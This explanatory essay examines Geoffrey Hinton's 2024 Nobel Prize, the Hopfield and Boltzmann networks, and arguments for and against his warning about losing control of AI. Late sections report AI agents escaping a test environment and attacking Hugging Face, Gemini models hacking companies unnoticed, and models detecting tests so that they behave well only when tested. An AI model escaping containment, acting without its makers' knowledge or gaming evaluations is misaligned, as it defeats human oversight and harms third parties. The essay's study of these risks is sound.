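# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and the warning about AI that came with it

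## What the prize honoured and what standing it gives a warning about AI

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, in equal shares. The Academy's *Press release* (2024) gives the citation as "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. Almost everything people now call artificial intelligence (AI) runs on such networks.

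Hinton, born in London in 1947, earned a first degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in AI, then worked on neural networks through decades when most computer scientists thought them hopeless. From 2014 he divided his time between Toronto and Google. According to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), he resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. His main worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The prize gave him nine weeks of opportunities to speak publicly, and he repeated the warning at most of them.

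- 8 October 2024: the Academy's press conference. Hinton joined by telephone from a California hotel at about three in the morning and spoke of "the threat of these things getting out of control".
- 8 October: a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize website, in which Hinton asked governments to make large companies spend more on safety research, meaning research to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.
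- 8 October: a press conference at the University of Toronto, which included a remark about the firing of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.
- October: an answer to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, about how the award fits with the warnings.
- 6 December: a filmed interview in Stockholm. Hinton separated misuse, which is harm done by people who remain in charge of an AI system, from the longer-term danger of systems taking over.
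- 7 December: a press conference at the Academy in Stockholm, which a photograph in Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, records.
- 8 December: the Nobel lecture, on the technical work, with questions afterwards.
- 10 December: the banquet speech, a short speech of thanks that ended on the existential threat from AI, a danger to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future.

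### The two networks

Hopfield's network, published in 1982, stores patterns and restores them from damaged copies. Each unit i has a state s_i, either +1 or −1, and each pair of units has a connection of strength w_ij. A single number, the energy, describes the whole network:

E = −(sum over pairs of w_ij s_i s_j)

A positive connection lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative connection lowers it when they differ. The formula comes from physics. Skuse (2024) explains in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* that it describes a simplified spin glass, a disordered material whose atoms behave like tiny magnets pulling on one another in conflicting ways.

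For example, a network of three units can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1) if each connection equals the product of the states of the two units it joins. That gives w_12 = −1, w_13 = +1 and w_23 = −1. Suppose the network then receives a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), in which the second unit is wrong. The three products w_ij s_i s_j are −1, +1 and −1, which sum to −1, so the energy is +1.

The network then updates its units one by one. Each unit adds up the states of the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its current state. The first and third units get zero, so they don't change. The second then gets (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −2, so it flips to −1. All three products are now +1, and the energy has fallen from +1 to −3. No further flip can lower it, and the network has recovered the stored pattern.

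Of the eight possible states, only the stored pattern and its mirror image (−1, +1, −1) have energy −3. The other six have energy +1. A copy with one wrong unit returns to the pattern, while a copy with two wrong units settles into the mirror image. Larger networks can hold several patterns, each at the bottom of its own energy valley, but the valleys merge when there are too many patterns.

A Hopfield network moves only to states of lower energy. It can recall stored patterns, but it can't represent one pattern as more typical than another. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and Terry Sejnowski developed and published with David Ackley in 1985, uses the same energy but moves between states partly at random. Once it has run long enough, the probability of finding it in any one state is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is a temperature that sets how random the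 moves are. In the three-unit network at T = 1, the stored pattern is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as any one of the damaged states. The machine spends about 47% of its time in the pattern, 47% in its mirror image, and the remaining 5% or so in the other states. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more equal.

Learning means adjusting the connections until the machine, running freely, produces the sort of patterns that the data contain. The machine has visible units, which carry the data, and usually hidden ones, which do not. In one phase the trainer fixes the visible units to real examples, lets the hidden units settle, and records the average of s_i s_j for every pair. In the other phase the trainer lets the whole machine run free and records the same averages. The change to each connection is then

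change in w_ij ∝ (average of s_i s_j under data) − (average of s_i s_j when running free)

The connection between two units grows if they agree more often when the network is shown data than when it runs freely, and shrinks if they agree less often. Learning stops when the two rates of agreement match for every pair. Changing a connection requires information only about the two units it joins, which convinced Hinton and Sejnowski that they had found out how the brain learns.

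They had not, and the method was very slow, because the machine had to settle before anyone could take the averages. Hinton later removed the connections within each layer to produce the "restricted" Boltzmann machine, which the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024) calls pivotal for training networks with many layers.

Current systems use little of the procedure. Large language models learn by backpropagation, which traces an error at the output back through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. Hinton also did much to establish that method, but the Academy's press release does not mention it. Some more general features have lasted. Hidden units still find structure that no programmer put there, and a language model still picks its next word using probabilities of the Boltzmann form, including a temperature.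 The prize therefore honoured a forerunner of today's AI, and Skuse notes that a researcher now would call the networks of the 1980s rudimentary.

### Is it physics, and whose is it?

Hinton recalled in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that his first thought on getting the call from Stockholm was "I don't do physics", and he called himself "really a psychologist". Some physicists made the same objection with less good humour, saying that the work was computer science.

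Of the two main defences of the award, much the stronger is that the work drew its ideas from physics. It used the energy function of a spin glass and Boltzmann's probability distribution, and Hopfield came to the problem from condensed-matter physics. Ajay Gopinathan, a biophysicist at the University of California, Merced, made this argument in Scientific American's *Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning* (2024), describing the work as "physics inspired by biology". The weaker defence is that physicists find neural networks useful. Ellen Moons, who chairs the Nobel Committee for Physics, mentioned particle physics, materials science and astrophysics, but physicists also find programming languages useful, and nobody treats that as grounds for a physics prize. The origin of the ideas makes the award defensible, though more easily for Hopfield than for Hinton.

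The dispute over credit begins with Hinton's own account in the December interview. He said that he and Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield, worked equally on the Boltzmann machine, and that neither would have had the theory without the other. In the 1980s they agreed to split the money if a Nobel committee honoured only one of them. Hinton offered Sejnowski half of his share, but Sejnowski refused it because the award also covered later work in which he had played less of a part. They used the money to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". The Nobel rules allow three winners, and Hinton said that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person named".

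Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, makes the harsher complaint that the best-known figures in the field take credit for older work. He has long argued this and repeated it over this prize. He points to Shun'ichi Amari, who described a learning network of Hopfield's type in 1972, and to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. One can reply that the citation honours work that enabled what came later, and that Hinton and Sejnowski built on Hopfield's network rather than on Amari's. This is a good reply about influence, but it does not show who was first.

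Neither dispute weakens the warning much. Even if Amari deserved a share of the prize, Hinton still has about forty years of close experience with these systems. The weight of his warning depends on how much of it that experience covers.

### What the prize can vouch for

Hinton was open about wanting to use the prize. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview from October, he hoped it would "make me more credible" when he said that language models really understand what they say, a claim that linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky reject. By the time he left for Stockholm, he also hoped it would help his talks on AI risk. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said of those talks in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* (2024).

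Hinton's Nobel Prize for the Boltzmann machine is good evidence that he is competent to judge how a network represents language, which is close to what he has studied throughout his career. It is poor evidence that he is competent to judge whether networks will one day take control from people, because that also depends on how fast the technology improves, what companies do under competition, what governments will tolerate, and how a hostile system could reach anything that matters in the physical world.

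Cantrill (2026) makes this objection forcefully in *Fool's Expertise*. He argues that catastrophes result from long chains of causes that cross many fields, so understanding one link does not mean understanding the chain. American air-crash investigators send teams of specialists for this reason. Cantrill would rather trust a study of extinction risk by a team at the research organisation RAND, which consulted eleven colleagues: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. The team chose not to consult AI experts because it did not want to predict how AI's abilities would develop.

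Cantrill is right about the chain, but the choice of RAND undercuts the conclusion. The RAND report covers what an AI system would have to be capable of to cause extinction. By design, it leaves open whether such systems are coming, which is the link people like Hinton know most about. Without assessing that link, nobody can say that the whole chain is weak.

For the most part, Hinton says that AI might take over, not that it will. In the December interview he called people who think takeover inevitable crazy, along with people who are sure that all will be well, and concluded: "We really don't know." Experts are more reliable about what their field doesn't know than about what will happen. If one of the people who invented the method says that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than its makers, that is decent evidence that no established technique exists, since he would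 probably have heard of one. Hopfield said something close to this in an interview that Skuse quotes: one worries when things look very powerful "and you don't understand why they are". This lack of understanding is a reason to do research, but it doesn't support any particular probability of disaster.

The warning would have a different standing if the Nobel committee had honoured it together with the work, and Hinton has suggested that the committee did. When BetaKit asked him in October how he reconciled the award with his fears, he answered that the committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, according to *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. But the citation names only discoveries and inventions, and the accompanying press release does not mention risk.

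Moons did raise the subject twice. At the October announcement she said that the rapid development of machine learning "has also raised concerns about our future" and that people carry a collective responsibility for using it safely and ethically. At the ceremony on 10 December she again spoke of a duty to see that the systems "are used in a safe and ethical way". Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chairs the board of the Nobel Foundation, brought up the atomic bomb at the same ceremony and called for international collaboration on AI and genetic technologies. The institution was plainly uneasy, but both of Moons's remarks were about how people use the technology. They therefore address misuse rather than loss of control, which is the most disputed part of Hinton's warning. Polite concern expressed at a prize ceremony is also not a finding. Hinton's answer to BetaKit claims more than these remarks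 support.

### The radiologists, and Jensen Huang

If the prize is not evidence that Hinton is a good forecaster, his record might be. Critics often cite a prediction he made in 2016 at a machine learning conference in Toronto, where he said that people should stop training radiologists now. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his remarks.

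The ten years in Hinton's 2016 prediction have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in that time and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them unfilled for more than 60 days. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In November 2026, Jones (2026) found in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand and hospitals were short of the technologists who run the scanners.

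Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI will be able to do the diagnostic task from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation depended on what radiologists do all day, on regulation and on insurance, none of which he had studied. Interpreting images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and private insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once.

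Hinton's prediction about radiology held up better than his advice, but not well. According to Gans, most radiology models could still detect only one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them. Head counts and salaries can't be used to judge how good the models are, because the payment rule would keep radiologists employed even if a model read images perfectly.

Hinton conceded part of this to the New York Times in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to read most images together. The concession is welcome, but he is a little generous to himself, because "Stop training radiologists" was advice about a profession, whatever he had in mind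 about images. The timing error also matters because his warning about AI includes dates. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI smarter than people within roughly five to twenty years at 50%.

On 23 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disputed Hinton's warning in an interview with Ezra Klein. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, Huang replied, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," and added that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang also called the warning irresponsible and cited Hinton's advice about radiologists as evidence against it. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said.

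Hinton answered in a Guardian interview on 13 October, described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue AI agents as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He made that remark after agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

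Huang is right about the number. Nobody derived it from data, and Hinton himself told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". Accounts also differ on what the number refers to, with Scribner describing societal collapse and Constantin the end of humanity. The bus comparison doesn't justify the figure, because a passenger who hears "10%" refuses to board on the strength of trusting whoever worked it out, and Huang disputes that the 10% deserves such trust. The comparison does show that a danger needn't be probable to be worth acting on. A 1% risk would support that point almost as well, and Hinton would do better to say so and drop the figure.

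Huang's claim about "all of his predictions" is false. For decades Hinton held, against nearly everyone in computer science, that networks of simple units could learn to do complicated things, and he was right about the most important question in his field. Huang's company makes its money from such networks and has an obvious interest in people staying calm about AI. Huang's position is also closer to Hinton's than his tone suggests. In the same interview, he said that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

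Hinton's one great success should count for less than it seems to, because Nobel Prizes go to people whose unpopular ideas turned out to be right, and equally stubborn people whose ideas were wrong don't win them. Hinton knows this. In the December interview he advised young researchers to hold on to an unusual idea until they find out why it is wrong, and he added that most such ideas are wrong. He also said, "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say." That was an excellent trait for someone working on neural networks in 1985, but it is less reassuring in a forecaster, who has to listen to experts in the field concerned, such as radiologists. In any case, one success and one failed forecast about radiology make a short record, and neither concerns anything like loss of control over AI.

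The prize certainly made Hinton more famous. By December 2024 strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom, University of Toronto Mississauga reports. Invitations followed, including one to a webinar with Nobel Peace Prize laureates on AI and nuclear weapons. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for United States senators, led by Bernie Sanders. These are signs of greater access, some of which would have come anyway, since Hinton had been making headlines since 2023 and AI had become much harder to ignore. None of these accounts mentions a legislator, an executive or a researcher who came to a different view because of the prize, and it did not sway Huang or Cantrill. Klein did invoke Hinton against Huang, but in Cantrill's retelling the appeal was to a pioneer of AI, which Hinton had been for decades before the prize.

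## The warning in the banquet speech, premise by premise

Hinton's banquet speech is about 250 words long, and BetaKit printed it in full. One paragraph is about the promise of AI, the next about its near-term dangers, and the last about loss of control.

### Intuition, reasoning and who gains

Hinton began with AI's benefits. He said the new form of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning" and will give people knowledgeable assistants that raise productivity in almost every industry. If everyone shares the gains equally, he said, the result will be "a wonderful advance for all humanity".

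Intuition here means the quick judgement by which a person recognises a face or hears that a sentence is ungrammatical, and reasoning means working through steps. For decades most AI researchers tried to build reasoning machines by writing down rules in symbols, and neural networks succeeded first at tasks where nobody could write the rules down. The contrast was fair as history, but it no longer describes AI well. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton was delighted that an AI had just settled a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. By the end of the year AI systems had solved far more famous problems. Many mathematicians would agree that choosing an unexpected branch is an act of intuition, which is one way to defend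 Hinton's claim, but the AI also had to reason through the steps of the argument.

Hinton now has an account of how this happens. In a closed system such as mathematics, an AI can make conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved in a similar way. It began by imitating expert moves and became far stronger once it generated its own games to learn from. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with their own beliefs. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, there must be a mistake somewhere, and correcting it improves the model without any new data. In May he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which already looks cautious. Correcting the error in the speech therefore strengthens its last paragraph, because a machine that can reason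 is more likely to rival people than one that only has good intuition.

Hinton doesn't expect the condition about equal shares to hold. In September 2025 he said that rich people would use AI to replace workers, and he blamed capitalism for this rather than the technology. In the interview of 6 December 2024, published by Nobel Prize Outreach, he listed job losses under misuse, next to fake videos and cyberattacks. This stretches the meaning of "misuse", because a firm that replaces its clerks with software is using the software as the seller intended.

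### The near-term dangers

The second paragraph lists five dangers. AI has created "divisive echo-chambers" by showing people content that makes them indignant. Authoritarian governments use it for surveillance, and criminals use it for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money. Hinton said people may soon also use it to create terrible new viruses and weapons that choose whom to kill. In each case people still control the AI, or at least decide whether to use it.

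Phishing has the clearest record since the speech. Hinton said in the December interview that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in a year, "probably largely" because of language models. He gave no source for the figure, and he was guessing at the cause. Later allegations went well beyond deceptive emails. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of manipulating its programming tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets around the world, allegedly getting into several. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies predicted in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that such attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants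 among the likely victims. OpenAI has some interest in raising alarm because it wants defenders to use its models, but it is also admitting, against its own interest, that products like its own help attackers.

For surveillance and viruses, the best evidence also comes from Anthropic. On 10 September 2026, the company described how "bad actors" had repeatedly got past its safeguards. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists their aims as cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance, and developing conventional and biological weapons. Millar writes that they often succeeded, but doesn't break down the successes by type. For viruses, this is evidence that people have tried, but not that anyone has engineered an epidemic.

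Hinton worries about viruses because "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thinks companies make this easier when they release a model's weights, the learned strengths of its connections, because anyone can then retrain the model for a new purpose. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Hinton asked governments and international organisations to give the dangers of misuse "urgent and forceful attention", because people who misuse AI can be deterred, regulated or arrested. In the last paragraph he asked instead for research into loss of control, where there is no such person to act against.

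### The argument about control

One can set out the last paragraph of the speech like this:

1. People will build machines more intelligent than themselves.
2. Nobody knows whether people can stay in control of such machines.
3. Companies driven by short-term profit will not put safety first.
4. Therefore, there is an urgent need for research on how to keep such machines from wanting control.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. It also requires that losing control would be very bad, which few people dispute, and that research could find an answer in time, which is much less clear. If research had little chance of success, the first two premises would be a reason not to build the machines. Premise 3 is meant to explain why the research won't happen by itself, and it depends on how companies behave rather than on anything about AI.

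The argument includes no probability of disaster, which is to its credit. Anyone certain of either doom or safety has to deny premise 2, because they claim to know how things will turn out. Hinton could therefore call both groups crazy without contradicting himself.

### Will people build such machines?

Hinton said in the December interview that nearly all leading researchers agree AI will surpass people, but they disagree about when. He gave even odds that it would happen in the next five to twenty years, then remembered that he had made the same guess a year earlier and changed the range to four to nineteen. This was a good correction, because a forecast that restarts every year can never be proved wrong. Counted from the end of 2023, his range runs from about 2028 to 2043.

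Hinton's view of the timing has changed little. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he called it plausible that AI would outdo people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE that EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* summarises. In a podcast of 6 October, which Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) describes, he said there may be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, since AI is starting to help develop the next generation of AI. This shorter estimate is for the time left to prepare and doesn't mean that superhuman machines will arrive in 2028.

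The best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded AMI Labs. LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He explained his reasons most clearly in Seoul on 12 October 2026, in remarks that 박 (2026) covers in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. In his view, AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, and it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no machine with superhuman powers will appear overnight.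 He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

Most of this is about today's AI, while Hinton's premise is about the future, so the two men could agree on every weakness of current models. LeCun also wants to fix those weaknesses. He argues for a new kind of AI that grasps its surroundings and predicts what to do next, as people do. If he succeeds, he will have helped to make premise 1 true. His exception for mathematics and software is also large. AI is itself software, and computers can check answers in both fields, which is the condition under which Hinton expects machines to improve without limit.

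The point about gradual progress is better. If AI improves in small steps, people can find and fix problems in a weak system before anyone builds a strong one. Aircraft became safe this way, over many decades and after many crashes. But gradual progress can still be fast, and it only helps if people use the time. Hinton would presumably answer the aircraft comparison with what he told the Guardian in October, as Constantin reports: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

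Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and now in Paris, complains instead that the idea of superintelligence harms technology and young people when it dominates public debate. He called it "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Libération, translated in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf 2026), though he doesn't call the idea absurd. He also says that many of those who spread it are naive 25-year-olds who have never built a real product. That description doesn't fit Hinton, who was 78 at the time. Jordan may be right about the tone of the debate, but his complaint gives no reason to think that premise 1 is false.

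### Does it matter whether they understand?

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that language models don't understand language. They argue that people are born with a capacity for grammar of a particular kind and use words to express thoughts about the world, whereas a model learns which words tend to follow which. A model could also learn the statistics of a language no child could ever pick up, so in their view its fluency is weak evidence that it understands. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised a similar objection after Hinton's appearance in New York. In a reply that Lichtenberg quotes, Marcus wrote that researchers are not creating beings but "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings". He also cited Pope Leo XIV, who had said that week that true comprehension comes from experience.

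Hinton replies that predicting words well requires understanding them. Programmers write a procedure for learning, not the knowledge itself, and the network then extracts structure from the data, much as a brain does. He thinks those who call this "just a statistical trick" are ignoring the evidence.

The warning depends less on this dispute than both sides suppose. Premise 1 requires a machine that outperforms people at planning and acting, whether or not it is conscious. A chess program wins without knowing what chess is. Lichtenberg therefore seems mistaken in writing that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about AI being a new kind of being. A lack of understanding would matter if it limited performance, but the past year's results, at least in mathematics, have gone against people who expected a low limit.

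### Can people stay in control?

Hinton supports premise 2 by saying that he knows of hardly any cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. The only good example he can think of is a baby controlling its mother. He said in December 2024 that even there the gap in intelligence is small, and that "evolution had to put a lot of work into making that happen".

This is thin evidence. Managers often supervise employees more intelligent than they are, with the help of contracts, salaries and courts. People also design AI and choose what to train it on, whereas no animal designed the more intelligent animal that came to dominate it. Hinton can answer that managers and employees differ far less in intelligence than people and a superintelligence would, and that designing a network's training is not the same as designing its behaviour. Both answers are reasonable, and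 they show that past cases can't settle the question, which is all that premise 2 claims.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about how to control AI. A baby can't overpower its mother or lock her in, but it gets its way because she cares what happens to it. People likewise use "controlling AI" to mean two different things. One is restraining a system by cutting it off from the internet, watching what it does and keeping a working off switch. The other is shaping what the system wants, so that it wouldn't do harm even if it could. In the speech, Hinton asked for research on shaping, to learn how to stop the new beings "from wanting to take control".

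A machine needn't be hostile to want that. Hinton told Channel 4 News that it might have an ordinary aim and find people in the way, and then it "could easily get rid of us" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

Hinton compares shaping an AI to raising a child. Developers can reward good behaviour and punish bad, but children learn mostly from what they see. So he objects to training chatbots on everything available, including the diaries of serial killers, because nobody would teach a child to read from those. Someone who accepts Marcus's view can agree with Hinton here, because even if a model is a kind of fiction, it matters a great deal which character it plays and whether it stays in character.

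Attempts to restrain AI systems failed several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, during a supposedly secure test. Millar recounts that the agents coordinated for months to break out and then attacked Hugging Face's systems together, calling themselves a "collective". In September, OpenAI disclosed further breaches, and Google said that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May without its knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun attributes the failures to leaks in the test environments.

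A gap in containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they looked for one. Their looking was a failure of shaping. Although the agents acted against their makers' wishes, the incidents fall short of a full loss of control, because no account suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop them once it knew.

Developers have become better at training models to behave well in situations like those in training, and most users get a polite and obliging assistant. The good behaviour carries over less reliably to unfamiliar situations, and determined people can still persuade models to misbehave. Checking a model's behaviour is also hard. Hinton said in the December interview that bias is easier to measure in AI than in people, because one can freeze a model, whereas people behave better when they notice they are being measured. He called this "the Volkswagen effect", after the cars that detected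 emissions tests. But models can now often detect that they are being tested, so a good result may show only that the model behaves well in tests.

In July, staff at the leading AI firms, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's head of research, petitioned the American government to help slow the automation of AI development (Euronews, 2026). They saw "a real risk" that capability would accelerate beyond their ability to understand or control the results. All this supports premise 2 as Hinton stated it, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

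### Hopfield's worry

John Hopfield also warned about AI on the day of the award, but his concern was different from Hinton's. He said that, as a physicist, he found it unnerving not to understand a technology well enough to know its limits.

Physicists have this kind of knowledge about his own network. They worked out that, with the standard rule for setting its connections, a Hopfield network can store roughly 0.14 random patterns per unit. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 140 patterns, and beyond that its recall collapses. Nobody can do a calculation like this for a large language model. Developers find out what a model can do by trying it, sometimes after release.

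Hopfield's worry doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people or to want anything, so LeCun's objections hardly apply to it. It also matters for Hinton's remedy, because without some understanding of how a network works, it is difficult to tell a machine that cares about people from one that has learned to look as if it does. Doctors did use anaesthetics for a century without knowing how they worked, but they ran trials and learned the safe doses, so they knew the drugs' limits.

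### How Hinton's view has moved

By October 2026 Hinton was asking for something similar for AI. At the briefing for American senators, he had liked the idea of requiring companies to prove an advanced model safe before release, as drug makers do, with independent reviewers judging the evidence. Huxiu calls this the clearest new proposal in the podcast. Companies now mostly release models first and deal with accidents afterwards.

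His hopes have changed more. In August 2025 he began saying that companies should give AI "maternal instincts". By May 2026 he was arguing that competition between companies resembles the competition between warring bands of chimpanzees that shaped human nature. He said it will produce beings that aren't nice to us, and he would prefer many small bets on making better beings. "So we should make them so they really care about us ..." he told The Telegraph at Starmus.

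In December 2024 the mother and baby were an example of the weaker party in control, but now the mother is in charge and people have to hope that she is kind. Hinton told Channel 4 in November 2026 that too little effort goes into working out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI". That is a very different question from whether we can stay in control of it. A caring AI might keep everyone alive and still make the important decisions, as mothers do. That would be much better than extinction, but humanity would have lost control over its own future, which was half of the warning.

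EconoTimes reports that Hinton himself also raised a technical difficulty, which is that a system able to rewrite its own code might stop caring. One answer is that a system that really cared would want to go on caring, just as a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. This is a decent argument, but it applies only to a system that already cares in the right way, and nobody knows how to build one.

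His tone has also darkened. In remarks that TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported on 4 November 2026, he said that humanity might have been "better off never developing" AI, and that it may take a serious incident, such as an attack on the financial system or the power supply, before governments regulate it properly. Two weeks earlier at Starmus, he had said that the benefits are too great to abandon the technology. The two statements are compatible, since one can regret a technology and still see no way to give it up. He now wants AI development to slow down. Kennedy reports that he is glad Anthropic talks about the dangers but doubts its argument that it must press on in case China gets there first.

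On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the signatories want developers to keep such models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary promises inadequate. A month earlier, six large companies had signed such promises at the White House, with no formal means of enforcement. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that developers would have to report every containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the scientists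 drafted the letter because models were breaking out during tests.

The proposal is much more modest than the speech. It covers one kind of danger, doesn't mention what machines want, and doesn't require its supporters to believe in superintelligence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a similar international board. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks the EU's existing AI Act is enough. LeCun did not sign and attributed the recent incidents to engineering failures, but the proposed body would deal with such failures. He likes to compare AI with jet aircraft, which are safe largely because regulators certify them before they carry passengers and investigators publish the causes of crashes.

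## The remark about Sam Altman's firing and the claim that profit comes before safety

Hinton had also complained about profit two months before the banquet speech, that time naming Sam Altman. At the University of Toronto's press conference on 8 October 2024, he thanked his students, who had "gone on to do great things", and said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman". When someone later asked him why, he answered that Altman had turned out over time to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud* (Hetzner, 2024) reports both remarks, and BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* reports the first.

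Hinton's banquet speech doesn't mention Altman, although people often place the remark in his acceptance speech. The confusion may have arisen because the speech mentions companies "motivated by short-term profits" and a BetaKit headline called it an acceptance speech. The University of Toronto's *In his words*, a selection of excerpts from the press conference, includes the thanks to the students but not the sentence about Altman.

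Hinton's remark suggests that OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. His explanation of the remark is a different claim, that Altman put profit before safety. In his banquet speech, Hinton extended this second claim to any company that seeks short-term profit. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Why the board fired Altman

The student whose role in firing Altman made Hinton proud was Ilya Sutskever. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in images far more reliably than earlier programs. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, became its chief scientist and sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. On 17 November 2023 he and three other directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, fired Altman. Many staff threatened to leave, and four days after the firing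 the board decided to take Altman back. Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part in the firing and voted for Altman's return.

The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. In December 2023 a committee of the new board, which took over when Altman returned, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

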